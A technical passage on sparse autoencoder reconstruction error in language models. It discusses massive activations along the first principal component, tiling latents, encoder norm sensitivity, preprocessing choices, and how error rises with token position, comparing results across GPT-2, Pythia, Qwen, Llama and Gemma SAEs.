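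Total FVU is of little use for comparing these models, because most of its variation comes from the size of each model's massive activations, which is unrelated to the quality of the SAE. Total FVU varies by a factor of 180, while content FVU varies by a factor of three, and the two scores rank the models very differently. The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance, the best result in the table, but has the worst content FVU. Pythia-70M has the third-worst total FVU and the best content FVU.

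The content scores are respectable for such small dictionaries. Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with a version of principal component analysis that picks the 64 components outside PC1 with the largest values for each token. This baseline left 21% to 64% of the content variance unexplained and did worse than the SAE in every model. Larger dictionaries would lower the error further. In a separate run on GPT-2, doubling the number of latents reduced content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131.

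Evaluating only ordinary tokens does not reliably expose the hidden error. On those tokens, the Qwen SAE had an FVU of 0.014 but a content FVU of 0.278. The likely reason is that the extreme tokens, though less than 2% of Qwen's tokens, lie so far out that they pull the mean activation away from all the others. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the ordinary tokens about 280 units from the mean along PC1, while their deviation in all other directions combined is typically about 65. Nearly all of their "variance" is then a shared offset that an SAE can easily reproduce. Recomputing the mean on ordinary tokens alone should remove this effect.

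The ratio 1/(1 − w1) also fails for SAEs that reconstruct PC1 badly, such as those trained without the extreme tokens. In GPT-2, about 30% of such an SAE's error lies along PC1. The filtered SAE for Pythia-1.4B had a total FVU of 0.080 but a content FVU of 1.85, nearly twice the error of always predicting the mean.

### Tiling

An accurate reconstruction of PC1 does not imply that the dictionary contains a latent for PC1. Take the invented first token again, with a sink part of length 3,000 along v. One latent pointing along v can reconstruct this part with an activation of 3,000. Two latents that point mostly elsewhere can do it equally well. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v, and let the two latents have the directions

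d₊ = 0.3 v + 0.954 u

d₋ = 0.3 v − 0.954 u

Both directions have length one. If each latent has an activation of 5,000, each contributes 1,500 along v, for a total of 3,000. One latent also contributes 4,770 along u and the other contributes 4,770 in the opposite direction, so these parts cancel.

Delisle and Tan call this tiling, and they call the latents involved tiles. Any perpendicular direction can serve as u, so there are infinitely many such pairs, all with zero error. A second training run could settle on a perpendicular direction unrelated to the first run's. Its two latents would have a cosine of only 0.09 with the first run's latents, even though both pairs reconstruct exactly the same thing.

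The TopK loss is the same for these solutions because TopK limits the number of active latents, not the size of their activations. An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, whose activation is 3,000, than for the two tiles, whose activations sum to 10,000. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the optimal solution when a plain SAE encodes a single number. This solution uses one latent if the number is usually zero, and otherwise two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for positive values and one for negative.

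The proof that tiling carries no penalty covers only an isolated direction, but trained SAEs do contain tiles. Delisle and Tan sorted latents by their alignment with PC1, measured as the squared cosine between the two directions, and checked whether each latent had a close match in an SAE trained with another seed. Latents with almost no alignment had matches at the normal rate for the dictionary. Latents with intermediate alignment, starting at 0.01 or 0.03 depending on the model, had matches at most 2.6% of the time. These latents are the tiles, and each model has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of the latents in use. Latents with an alignment of at least 0.6 are rare, and five of the ten dictionaries have none, but those that exist recur in every run.

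Gemma-2-2B has two of these highly aligned latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that a pair of latents with opposite directions reconstructs most of PC1 in Google's released SAEs for the same model. Changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove such latents. However, Google trained those SAEs without BOS tokens, so this pair may not represent the sink direction.

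Delisle and Tan also measured the cancellation. For the latents most aligned with PC1, they added up the squared lengths of the components perpendicular to PC1, then divided by the squared length of the components' sum. Without cancellation, this ratio should be about 1, and random sets of latents gave 0.89 to 0.99. The aligned latents gave 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

At sink tokens, nearly all the active latents are tiles. In the three models where Delisle and Tan counted, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations had an alignment of at least 0.01 with PC1. This is probably because even a latent slightly aligned with PC1 receives a very large input at a sink, so it displaces latents that represent the actual word. The number of tiles also depends on how many latents can be active, since GPT-2 SAEs with 32 active latents had 35 tiles instead of 65.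 On ordinary tokens, latents aligned with PC1 took up only 2.9 of the 64 places in GPT-2 and 1.3 in Pythia-1.4B, but 26.9 in Qwen-2.5-7B, possibly because Qwen's ordinary tokens share a large offset.

### Unstable latents at the top of the ranking

SAEs normally depend somewhat on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with its counterpart in the other SAE was at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared only 30% of them. They also found TopK SAEs less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

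The latents that matter most to a model are often less likely than others to recur across runs. Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero in the reconstruction and ranked latents by the resulting rise in loss. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, only 4% to 13% of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, showed the opposite pattern, with 87% and 92% of the top 50 shared.

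Tiling explains the inversion. In the example, removing one of the two latents leaves an error 5,000 units long, which is longer than the sink part, while removing both leaves an error of only 3,000. A tile removed on its own therefore looks extremely important, mainly because nothing then cancels the other tiles' sideways parts.

To check this, Delisle and Tan tested each of the top 50 latents individually, removing one part of its contribution at a time. In GPT-2, removing the sideways part produced 97% of the loss increase from removing the whole latent, while removing the part along PC1 produced 1%. But when they removed the parts of all 50 latents together in Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose by 4.4 for the parts along PC1 and by 2.0 for the sideways parts. The model does depend on PC1, but a ranking based on removing one latent at a time mostly measures the effect of breaking the cancellation.

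Replacing activations with zero contributes to the problem. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's nonzero activations with other nonzero activations of the same latent, sharing among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 5.5% to 83%. The same change raised it only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so using nonzero replacements is not a general solution. Calculating the ranking without the first position raised sharing in GPT-2 to 70%, as expected in a model whose only sink is the first token.

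These results can be reconciled with those of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and removed randomly chosen unstable latents, meaning those that recur in almost no other run. This barely affected reconstruction or loss, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. A random sample of unstable latents contains few tiles, while the top of an ablation ranking consists mostly of tiles. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across the whole dictionary, between 0.11 and 0.19. The relationship is inverted only among roughly the first 150 latents in the ranking.

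Researchers usually select those latents for closer study. In Pythia-1.4B, one language model wrote descriptions of the top 100 latents and another used them to predict where each latent would be active. The predictions scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.77 for randomly chosen latents. Delisle and Tan also tried to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. This never worked with the original ranking in Pythia-1.4B, but it worked in 32% of cases after they excluded every latent with an alignment of at least 0.01. Excluding latents this way requires no retraining and leaves the SAE's error unchanged.

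Unstable latents and reconstruction error are separate problems, since adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 made dictionaries far more reproducible but almost no more accurate. In Delisle and Tan's experiment, the penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Latents with intermediate alignment increased from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, but 72% of them now recurred across seeds. The penalty therefore did not simply replace the tiles with one latent along PC1, although the argument about activation sizes might suggest that it would.

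### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan address this by keeping PC1 out of the SAE. They compute the mean and PC1 from the training activations, subtract both from each activation, and train the SAE on what is left. Before passing a reconstruction to the model, they add back the mean and the token's exact PC1 component. The sinks keep working, and the SAE no longer needs latents to represent them. The next table compares these SAEs with the standard ones.

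| Model | Reduction in content FVU | Loss increase, standard | Loss increase, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.2% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.4% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.6% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.2% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
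| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Content error fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Sharing among the top 50 rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the models that had shown the inversion. The new SAEs have a slight advantage in this comparison because they use one number for PC1 in addition to 64 active latents. With 63 latents plus that number, they kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% of it in the three other models tested.

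The loss increase often fell by a larger proportion than the error. In Pythia-6.9B, content error fell by 1.9% and the loss increase by 10.6%. This may be due to the improvement at sink tokens, where an error can affect many later predictions. Delisle and Tan found that the average squared error outside PC1 fell by 57% in GPT-2, 62% in Pythia-1.4B and 88% in Qwen at tokens with massive activations, but by only 1.9%, 0.8% and 15% at ordinary tokens.

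In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, these tokens are too few for such improvements to change the total much. They make up 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2, and their average error outside PC1 was already less than half that of an ordinary token, so they accounted for about 0.6% of the standard SAE's content error. In Pythia-1.4B they accounted for about 1.2%. In Qwen, however, massive-activation tokens had 18 times the error of ordinary ones and accounted for roughly a quarter of the content error. Whitening, which evens out the variance of all directions before training, lowered Qwen's content error by about as much as removing PC1 did.

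Massive activations make content error hard to see in a pooled score, but they cause only a small part of it. With PC1 removed, the SAEs still leave 11% to 28% of the content variance unexplained. This remaining error is at least 95% of the original content error in eight models and two thirds of it in Qwen. The Gemma models have the weakest PC1, but their content FVUs are in the middle of the range. Content FVU is also a pooled score and can conceal differences between tokens. For example, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares two SAEs with the same overall variance explained, one of which fails on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

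Vision models allow a further check because researchers can remove most of their massive activations. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, and a few background patches often develop extremely large norms. Register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image, can take over the role of these patches. In the vision model DINOv2-base, PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan's SAEs had a total FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. In a version trained with registers, PC1 accounted for 4% of the variance, total FVU was 0.428 and content FVU was 0.441. Total FVU was therefore more than 30 times higher with registers, while content FVU was less than a third higher. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, also found that SAEs reconstruct the extreme patches very accurately by pooled measures. In their base-size DINOv2 model,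 FVU was 0.001 on those patches and 0.039 on all patches. Their BatchTopK SAE used an average of 7 active latents on an extreme patch and 29 on patches overall, so SAEs need far fewer than the 63 latents that TopK SAEs use at a sink.

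## How token norm changes which latents are selected

Massive activations are the extreme end of a range. Ordinary tokens also differ in norm, though by much smaller factors, and the usual SAE encoder responds to these differences too. Leaving out the constant b_enc, the encoder's score for latent i is the inner product of the activation x with that latent's encoder vector w_i, which equals

w_i · x = ‖w_i‖ ‖x‖ cos(w_i, x)

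The cosine measures how well the activation's direction matches the latent's. The norm ‖x‖ is the same for every latent, so doubling it doubles every score without improving any of these matches.

### A shared budget

In a TopK SAE, a token's norm doesn't affect which latents it gets, because multiplying all of its scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. But BatchTopK ranks scores across tokens. Suppose two tokens have norms of 100 and 200, and each has cosines of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with four latents of its own. Multiplying norm by cosine gives scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 for the lower-norm token and 80, 60, 40 and 20 for the higher-norm one. If the budget is two latents per token on average, the four highest scores are 80, 60, 40 and 40, so the higher-norm token gets three latents and the lower-norm token gets one.

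This allocation minimises squared error when the latents' directions are perpendicular. Including a latent with activation f then lowers the squared error by f², so the largest scores in the batch give the largest reductions. In the example, the total squared error is 36,800, compared with 37,500 if each token had two latents. But the average relative error is higher, at 77.5% instead of 75%.

The same thing happens after training, when BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 35 and encoder vectors of length one, a latent needs a cosine of 0.35 to be active on the short token, 0.175 on the long one, and 0.012 on a sink token of norm 3,000. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so chance overlap could activate thousands of latents on the sink token unless the encoder has learned to prevent it.

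### How much of the norm the model uses

A shared budget is a poor fit for the model if errors on long tokens matter no more to it than errors on short ones. In most recent models, including Qwen and Llama, the rescaling before each attention or MLP block is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖ ⊙ g

Here g is a learned vector that rescales each coordinate and is the same for all tokens. Doubling x does not change the result. The norm of x still matters indirectly, because the residual stream itself is not rescaled, and a block's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

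In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler measured how much the direction and norm of activations each affect Qwen3-8B's output, without using an SAE. They took random pairs of tokens and swapped either the directions or the norms of their activations. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms. Part of this gap probably arises because most norms are similar, so swapping them changes little. When they instead multiplied norms by factors between 0.5 and 5, a random change of direction had only 3.5 times the effect of the norm change at layer 18 and 2.2 times at layer 9. Large changes in norm therefore do affect the output, though less than changes in direction.

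### A cosine-scored encoder

Naihin and Stambler then changed the encoder so that training could decide how much norm to use. Their score is

s_i = e^b ‖x‖^a cos(w_i, x) + b_enc,i

where x is now the activation minus the decoder's constant vector. With a = 1 this is the ordinary inner product up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 the norm has no effect. Training starts at a = 0 and adjusts both a and b. The scale factor is necessary because a cosine is never larger than 1, so the latents' activations would be too small to rebuild a vector with a norm in the hundreds. An early version without it explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its latents stopped activating.

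The comparison between the cosine encoder and a standard one used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents, used BatchTopK with an average of 80 active latents, and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. In one cosine version, all latents shared an exponent, which settled at 0.26. In the other, each latent had its own exponent. These exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

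The table shows the fraction of variance explained (1 − FVU), overall and for four equal groups of tokens sorted by norm.

| Tokens | Standard | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |

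Across the three lowest-norm quarters, the unexplained fraction falls slightly as norm rises, from about 26% to 22%. All three encoders show this pattern, so the inner-product score can't be its cause. In the highest-norm quarter, the standard SAE fails completely, with reconstructions 9.5 times as long as the activations. An SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained independently scored −136 on the same test.

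### Reconciling −184 with 0.77

These results are hard to reconcile with an overall score of 0.77. If a reconstruction is 9.5 times as long as the activation, its error is at least 8.5 times as long, and its squared error is at least 72 times the activation's squared norm. If this were typical of the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the pooled score for all tokens would be far below zero.

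Naihin and Stambler explain in a footnote that they divide each quarter's squared error by the variance within that quarter, which they describe as small compared with the variance of all tokens. This formula alone does not resolve the conflict, because the overall unexplained fraction could stay at 0.23 only if the variance within the longest quarter were less than 1/200 of the variance of all tokens. A quarter of all tokens in ordinary web text would then have almost the same activation vector.

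More likely, the two scores cover different tokens. This is one of the layers where about 0.8% of tokens have norms more than 20 times the median. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 99.1% of the variance with these tokens included and 2.5% without them. These tokens all fall in the quarter with the largest norms, and their distance from the other tokens would make the variance within that quarter very large, not small. An overall score that included them would mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs them. The actual score of 0.77 is very close to the scores for the other three quarters, as expected if it excluded these tokens.

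Another pair of numbers in *Size Doesn't Matter* suggests that its scores do not all cover the same tokens. For what appear to be the same two SAEs, trained on 50 million tokens, one appendix gives an explained fraction of about 0.72 and another gives at least 0.97. The paper does not specify which tokens each score covers, so this explanation is an inference. If it is correct, the −184 comes from attention sinks, which are at most about 1% of tokens, and is weak evidence about other high-norm tokens. The ordinary spread of norms may then cause much less reconstruction error than the table suggests.

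### Which latents the two encoders learn

Naihin and Stambler also matched latents between the standard and cosine dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their directions and a correlation of at least 0.7 between their activations. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 active latents, 55,789 had no match. These unmatched latents had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, compared with 57% for the cosine SAE's unmatched latents. Naihin and Stambler conclude that most of the standard dictionary responds to norm instead of content.

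Sinks may explain much of this result too. The tokens on which the unmatched standard latents activated had an average norm of 9,689, which is 48 times the average for sampled tokens. At most one token in 48 can have a norm that far above average, so a small group of extreme tokens must strongly influence this figure. The lack of a match is also weak evidence on its own, because standard SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their latents. The comparison does not include a second standard SAE to show how many latents would match when only the seed differs.

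The cosine encoder clearly outperforms the standard encoder on probing, which tests whether individual latents correspond to concepts a person would recognise. The probe measures how accurately the best single latent predicts each concept. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy rose from 66.7% with the standard encoder to 80.8% with the shared exponent and 81.3% with one exponent per latent. The largest gains were in identifying natural languages and programming languages, but accuracy still rose by 9 points without those two datasets. Descriptions written by a language model predicted when latents would be active about equally well in all three dictionaries, with success rates between 19% and 21%.

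Whether the cosine encoder learns better directions is less clear. Naihin and Stambler attribute about 87% of the probing gain to latents that the standard SAE never learns. But when they swapped the scores between SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, without changing any weights, the standard dictionary's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 76.3% with the cosine score, close to the 76.6% of an SAE trained with that score. The cosine dictionary's accuracy fell to 69.8% with the standard score. At this training length, the gain therefore comes from how the encoder scores the latents. Training with the cosine score is still necessary, because swapping it in afterward lowered the standard SAE's explained fraction from 0.71 to 0.60.

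Competition between tokens explains only part of the cosine encoder's advantage. Its lead was 11.8 points with BatchTopK and between 5 and 7 points with ordinary TopK, where the norm cannot affect the ranking. Reducing the weight of high-norm tokens in training, by dividing each token's loss by its squared norm, raised the standard SAE's accuracy only from 53.0% to 53.6%, compared with 64.8% for the cosine encoder.

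The advantage also varies between tasks and models, and was 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B. The standard encoder did better than the version with one exponent per latent on only one task, judging whether product reviews were positive, where it scored 91.5% compared with 88.0%. Naihin and Stambler suggest that norm carries information about sentiment, but this single result is weak support because the version with a shared exponent scored 92.4% on the same task.

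The exception for models that use LayerNorm is more substantial. The cosine score loses its advantage in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. Naihin and Stambler removed individual latents' directions from the activation and checked which score better predicted the effect on the model's output. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was better for nearly all latents at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. They suggest that LayerNorm lets some information about norm through because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, but they have not tested this directly. The explanation seems insufficient, since LayerNorm also divides by the standard deviation of the coordinates and so, like RMSNorm, cancels any overall change of scale.

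It is also unknown how far these results apply to JumpReLU SAEs, such as those for the Gemma models. Their fixed threshold should favour high-norm tokens in the same way, but Naihin and Stambler could not train JumpReLU SAEs with a comparable number of active latents.

### Fixed scaling, unit norm and whitening

Researchers more often handle differences in token norm by rescaling activations before training than by changing the encoder. The three common rescaling methods differ in which errors the training loss penalizes most.

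Fixed scaling divides every activation by the same number. This makes it easier to reuse training settings across layers but leaves the relative sizes of all errors unchanged, so tokens with large activation norms and high-variance directions still contribute more to the loss.

Unit-norm scaling divides each activation by its norm, usually after subtracting the mean, so that training minimises relative error. It also removes the norm from the encoder's input, so high-norm tokens no longer have an advantage when tokens share a budget of active latents. The norm has to be stored separately so that the reconstruction can be scaled back.

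Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. It divides the activation's component along each principal component by the square root of that component's variance λ_i, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by numbers close to zero. If e_i is the error along component i in the original units, the loss for one token becomes

Σ_i e_i² / (λ_i + ε)

After whitening, missing half the variation along a minor direction adds about as much to the loss as missing half the variation along PC1, if both variances are well above ε. Tokens with unusually large components still contribute more, so whitening does not give tokens equal weight.

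Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with each kind of preprocessing and converted the reconstructions back to the original units before measuring error. Their standard SAEs represent fixed scaling here because they subtract the mean without rescaling individual tokens. For Qwen and Gemma, the unit-norm rows show a variant that also subtracts the average of each token's coordinates. The last column shows the model's loss when the reconstructions replace the original activations.

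| Model | Preprocessing | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Standard | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Unit norm | 0.0044 | 0.138 | 4.129 |
| GPT-2 | Whitening | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 0.0091 | 0.221 | 3.196 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Unit norm | 0.0091 | 0.222 | 3.193 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Whitening | 0.0095 | 0.218 | 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Standard | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
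| Qwen-2.5-7B | Unit norm (variant) | 0.0006 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Whitening | 0.0010 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Standard | 0.0440 | 0.198 | 3.042 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Unit norm (variant) | 0.0434 | 0.195 | 3.038 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Whitening | 0.0491 | 0.200 | 3.041 |

Outside Qwen, the choice changes content FVU by less than 3% within each model. This suggests that the ordinary spread of norms causes little of the reconstruction error in TopK SAEs. The table cannot show whether unit-norm scaling helps low-norm tokens, because both FVUs give more weight to tokens that are further from the mean.

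In Qwen, the unit-norm variant raises content FVU by almost half, probably because it gives little weight to errors on massive-activation tokens during training. An error that is tiny relative to such a token's norm can still be large compared with the variance outside PC1, and the loss suggests that the model is sensitive to such errors.

Whitening has the worst total FVU in all four models but the best content FVU in three of them. In Qwen, it more than doubles total FVU but reduces content FVU by 39% and lowers the model's loss. Most of the remaining error in Qwen lies along PC1. PC1's variance is enormous, and an error that is small relative to that variance adds little to the SAE's training loss.

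The constant ε helps explain why whitening resembles PC1 removal in Qwen. Delisle and Tan set it to 1/10,000 of PC1's variance. PC1 holds 99.9% of Qwen's variance, so the other 3,583 directions have on average about 1/300 as much variance as ε. For most of them, ε almost entirely determines the divisor, so whitening mainly shrinks PC1 about a hundredfold relative to the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, the average remaining direction has slightly more variance than ε, so whitening does even out the variance of the smaller directions. The SAE then uses more of its capacity on directions that contribute little to pooled error, which may be why content FVU did not improve.

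The choice of scaling also affects how a trained SAE should be evaluated. Delisle and Tan tested one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which use unit-norm scaling, and found that content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times in the normalized units.

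## Error along the sequence

SAE error depends on a token's position in the text, even among ordinary tokens. Lieberum and colleagues measured this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents and texts of 1,024 tokens. They left out special tokens such as BOS and averaged the reconstruction loss separately at each position.

The loss starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The loss for attention outputs then keeps rising but is almost flat after 100 tokens. The residual-stream loss also keeps rising, but levels off more slowly. The loss for MLP outputs peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly. Other Gemma 2 models, layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves.

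Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct in GPT-2 small, using TopK SAEs and texts of only 64 tokens. They scale every activation to norm one, so growing norms cannot explain the rise in error. Growing norms could explain the rise in the Gemma curves, which appear to show absolute error. In GPT-2, Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, found that residual-stream norms are very slightly smaller later in a text, excluding the first token, whose norm is very large.

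The effect on the model's predictions is less clear because Lieberum and colleagues' measurements of the loss increase by position were very noisy. They saw signs of a slightly smaller increase at the first few tokens, mainly for the residual stream.

### What later tokens carry

Gao and colleagues suggest that the residual stream holds more features at later positions. A pronoun on the third page of a story can carry information about who is speaking, where the scene is set and what has just happened, while the second word of a text has only one word of context before it.

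The difference between the attention and MLP curves supports this. Attention can bring in more information when there is more preceding text. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that MLPs do a lot of local work, such as recognising short phrases, that needs only a few preceding words. That would explain why the MLP curve stops rising after about ten tokens. Still, it is hard to see why the two curves would differ if every part of the model simply had more to represent at later positions.

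The error probably also climbs steeply at the very start because few different activations are possible there. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the first position can have at most about 50,000 different activations, and a large dictionary could give each common one its own latent. By the third position, about 125 trillion token combinations are possible. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAEs reconstruct frequent short phrases with less error and fewer active latents than rare ones, as one would expect if they partly memorise common inputs. Memorisation should stop helping within a few tokens, so it can't explain why the residual-stream error keeps rising for much longer.

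*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that activations later in the sequence are richer. It compares activations from many different texts at each position to estimate their intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of quantities needed to describe how nearby activations differ. The intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position in both language models tested, but stayed almost constant in an artificial signal whose statistics did not depend on position.

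This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion well, although intrinsic dimension is only a rough stand-in for the number of features. Ten features add ten dimensions if they vary independently, but only one if they always appear in the same proportions. A high intrinsic dimension also doesn't necessarily lead to high error. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with too few active latents can keep its error low only by switching to different latents for nearby activations. A big enough dictionary could do this, but its latents would be harder to interpret.

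Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the preceding 500 activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. An SAE normally processes each token separately, so it can't use those earlier activations. They therefore built a model that first predicts part of the activation from earlier tokens and then describes the rest with a sparse code. On Gemma-2-2B, its normalised squared error on web text was 0.139, the same as a BatchTopK SAE's. Its error was lower on stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly higher on code (0.152 against 0.149).

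*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose latents can stay active from one token to the next. When every SAE was limited to the same number of its largest latent activations per token, the persistent SAEs reconstructed about as well as standard ones. The model from *Priors in Time* lost much of its accuracy under the same limit, because its prediction from context is spread over many latents. So the contextual part of an activation may be hard to describe sparsely even with access to earlier tokens. This evidence is limited because Lubana and colleagues did not train that part of their model to be sparse.

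An SAE also has to represent each token's position in the text, which GPT-2 encodes by adding a learned vector to the token's embedding. Gao and colleagues compared many SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found that the same two latents were always the most frequently active. One is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes stronger later in the text. The other is active on about 35% and is stronger towards the beginning, excluding the first position. Both frequencies are far above the 10% at which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense.

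Gao and colleagues think these two latents would be active even more often if TopK did not cut them off. When neither is among the k largest, the SAE has no obvious way to represent the token's position, so that part of the activation probably ends up in the error. When one is active, it takes one of the k places, which a latent about the text could have used.

### Does a fixed number of active latents cause the rise?

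Error rises along the sequence in both the GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs. In GPT-2, this could be because a TopK SAE cannot use more latents for later tokens. That limit doesn't explain the rise in Gemma, whose JumpReLU SAEs don't fix the number of active latents per token.

Letting the number of active latents vary does not prevent the rise in error, because each active latent still adds λ to the penalty. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, a latent with activation f is worth including only if f² is greater than λ. Suppose two tokens each have a squared norm of 100, and λ is 1.5. The early token has 20 features, of which ten contribute 8 each to the squared norm and ten contribute 2 each. The SAE includes all of them, so the error is zero. The later token has 40 features, of which 20 contribute 4 each and 20 contribute 1 each. The SAE leaves out the 20 smaller ones and misses 20% of the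 squared norm. Both tokens have 20 active latents, even though the later one has twice as many features.

Few studies have measured the number of active latents, and their results are mixed. He et al. trained their Llama-3.1-8B SAEs with TopK, then replaced it with a fixed threshold so that the number of active latents could vary. On texts of up to 8,192 tokens, an average of 55 latents were active in the last 1,024 tokens, compared with 50 on the training data, but this increase was not enough to keep the error from rising by 12%.

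Delisle and Tan ran many of the same released SAEs on Wikipedia texts of at most 128 tokens. The Llama SAEs had only 29 to 35 active latents on average, which is consistent with a count that grows with position. But in the eight SAEs they tested from the middle layers of Gemma 2, the count was within 3% of the average in Google's release label, which comes from much longer texts. Neither comparison isolates position, because the texts differed in kind as well as length. Still, the Gemma figures suggest that JumpReLU SAEs may use about as many latents early in a text as later, as in the invented example.

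*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) found only about 10 active latents on BOS, the first position, in GPT-2, using a method very similar to BatchTopK. This frees latents for all other tokens, but it doesn't show that later tokens get more than earlier ones.

If the fixed number of active latents were the main problem, SAEs with a variable number should have much lower error. In Lubana and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had only 2% to 4% less error than TopK. Larger benefits have been reported for other designs. Ayonrinde's SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same average number of active latents. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports significantly lower error on GPT-2 small from an encoder that sets the number for each token. *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates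 how complex a text is and assigns more latents to complex texts. These results are averages over positions, so they don't show whether later tokens benefit most. A direct test would train TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same activations and plot both error and active latents by position. For now, the fixed number looks like a contributing cause of the rise in TopK SAEs, but not the main one.

### Texts longer than the training texts

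Researchers often train SAEs on short texts, which causes a separate and much more severe problem when the SAEs are applied to longer texts. Training on short texts cannot explain the rise described so far, because Gao and colleagues saw that rise within the length they had trained on.

Bloom trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, using texts of 128 tokens. Anders and Bloom then ran them on texts of 1,024 tokens. The error changed reasonably up to position 128, but at later positions the squared error, the latents' activations and the loss increase all rose sharply. The SAEs activated so many more latents that their codes were no longer sparse, and they still reconstructed badly.

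The early layers were the worst affected. One participant in the post's discussion noted that the last layer's SAE worked on sequences of up to about 200 tokens, while layer 0's worked only up to its training length. Early layers also did worse on a test in which the model fills in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of a children's book. GPT-2 small normally chose the right word 41.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell close to zero when reconstructions replaced an early layer's activations, but it kept about two thirds of its original accuracy when they replaced a later layer's. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test with shorter passages, replacing early-layer activations did little harm.

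One likely cause is GPT-2's position vectors. An SAE trained on 128-token sequences has been trained with only the first 128 of them, so at position 500 its input includes a position vector that was absent from training. At layer 0 this is almost certainly the main problem, because the activation there is just the token's embedding plus the position vector. The explanation is less convincing for later layers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that activations there are about ten times larger, so the position vector itself makes up only a small part of them. Nobody in the discussion had tested the explanation by removing the position vector before encoding and adding it back afterwards.

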